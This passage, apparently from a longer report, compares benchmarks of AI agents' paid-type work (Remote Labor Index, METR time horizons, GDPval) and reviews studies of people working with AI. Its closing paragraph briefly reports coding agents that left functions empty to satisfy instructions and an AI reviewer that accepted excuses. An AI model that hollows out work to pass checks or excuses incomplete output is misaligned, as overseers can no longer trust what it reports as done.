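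The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building plans and video games. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, and half took less than 11.5 hours. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as a finished commission.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that agents can finish. It has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

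1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Task length is the time people take to do the task, and an agent may finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
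|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% of projects acceptable (Manus, October 2025) | About 20% (autumn 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | About 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025) | About 14.5 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

METR's later figure has an interval from 6 to 98 hours because the test had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Stronger models have come out since the later GDPval and METR results, so both probably understate what agents can do in December 2026.

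### Why the tests disagree

An 83% score on GDPval and a 20% score on the Remote Labor Index are compatible because the tests use different standards. On GDPval, the model's work has to be at least as good as one expert's, while on the Remote Labor Index it has to be good enough to pay for. The GDPval expert may have made mistakes, and a tie counts in the model's favour. The professional graders agreed with each other on only about 71% of comparisons, so preferences about layout or tone can also decide a close result.

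GDPval's tasks also come with a clear brief and the necessary files, and usually require a single set of documents. In an ordinary job, part of the work is finding out what the task is. When OpenAI shortened the briefs and left out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse.

A freelance project can fail through any of its parts, as in Kremer's formula. An agent might design a good product video but deliver it in a format that won't open. Among the failures the researchers examined in 2025, about 46% involved poor-quality work, 36% incomplete work and 18% corrupt or unusable files (the categories can overlap). Unusable files should be easier to fix than poor work, which may explain part of the rapid improvement since.

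METR's tasks are mostly in software, where models have had the most practice. Programs score nearly all of them, and a program can accept work that a colleague would reject. In March 2026 METR had maintainers of open-source projects review agents' solutions that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A rejected solution might fix the fault but break something else or ignore the project's conventions. The human completion times METR uses also come from people who were new to each task, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

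None of the three covers months of work for one client. The Remote Labor Index left out projects that needed conversation with the client or results that take months to appear, and GDPval gives its score after one exchange. Both choices make scoring practical, but they exclude the kind of work that scores worst in the table of properties.

### People and machines together

A team should in theory be able to beat both of its members. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. They disagree on 34% of questions, and when they do, the model is right about four out of five times. If the person always follows the model, the team scores 90%. If the person overrules the model in a random half of the disagreements, the team scores 80%. With perfect judgement about whom to trust, it would score 97%. The person therefore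 helps only by overruling the model when the person is more likely to be right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Compared with the better one alone, teams tended to do worse on decisions and better on creative work, although far fewer experiments covered creative work.

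The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who were good at the task seem to have been better at noticing when the AI was wrong. Most of these experiments predate widespread use of chatbots, so they are a better guide to human judgement than to current systems.

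Later studies show that people can also lower the result by communicating badly with the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users left out important symptoms and sometimes didn't adopt a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but they still depend on what the user tells them.

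Experts can also lose time by using AI. In a 2025 METR study, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers had declined to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, so the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit.

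Breast screening shows that dividing a task well between software and experts can help the experts. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support. The procedure fixed in advance when the software and the radiologists would each act, so the radiologists didn't have to decide for each scan how much help they needed.

In the software rewrites, people added little by correcting individual lines, because the compiler and tests did that faster. Sumner helped most when the agents followed an instruction in a way nobody wanted, such as by leaving functions empty. Heumann helped most by replacing a reviewer that accepted excuses with a script. Both needed to know what the finished program was for, since a supervisor without that knowledge can only approve what the agents produce.
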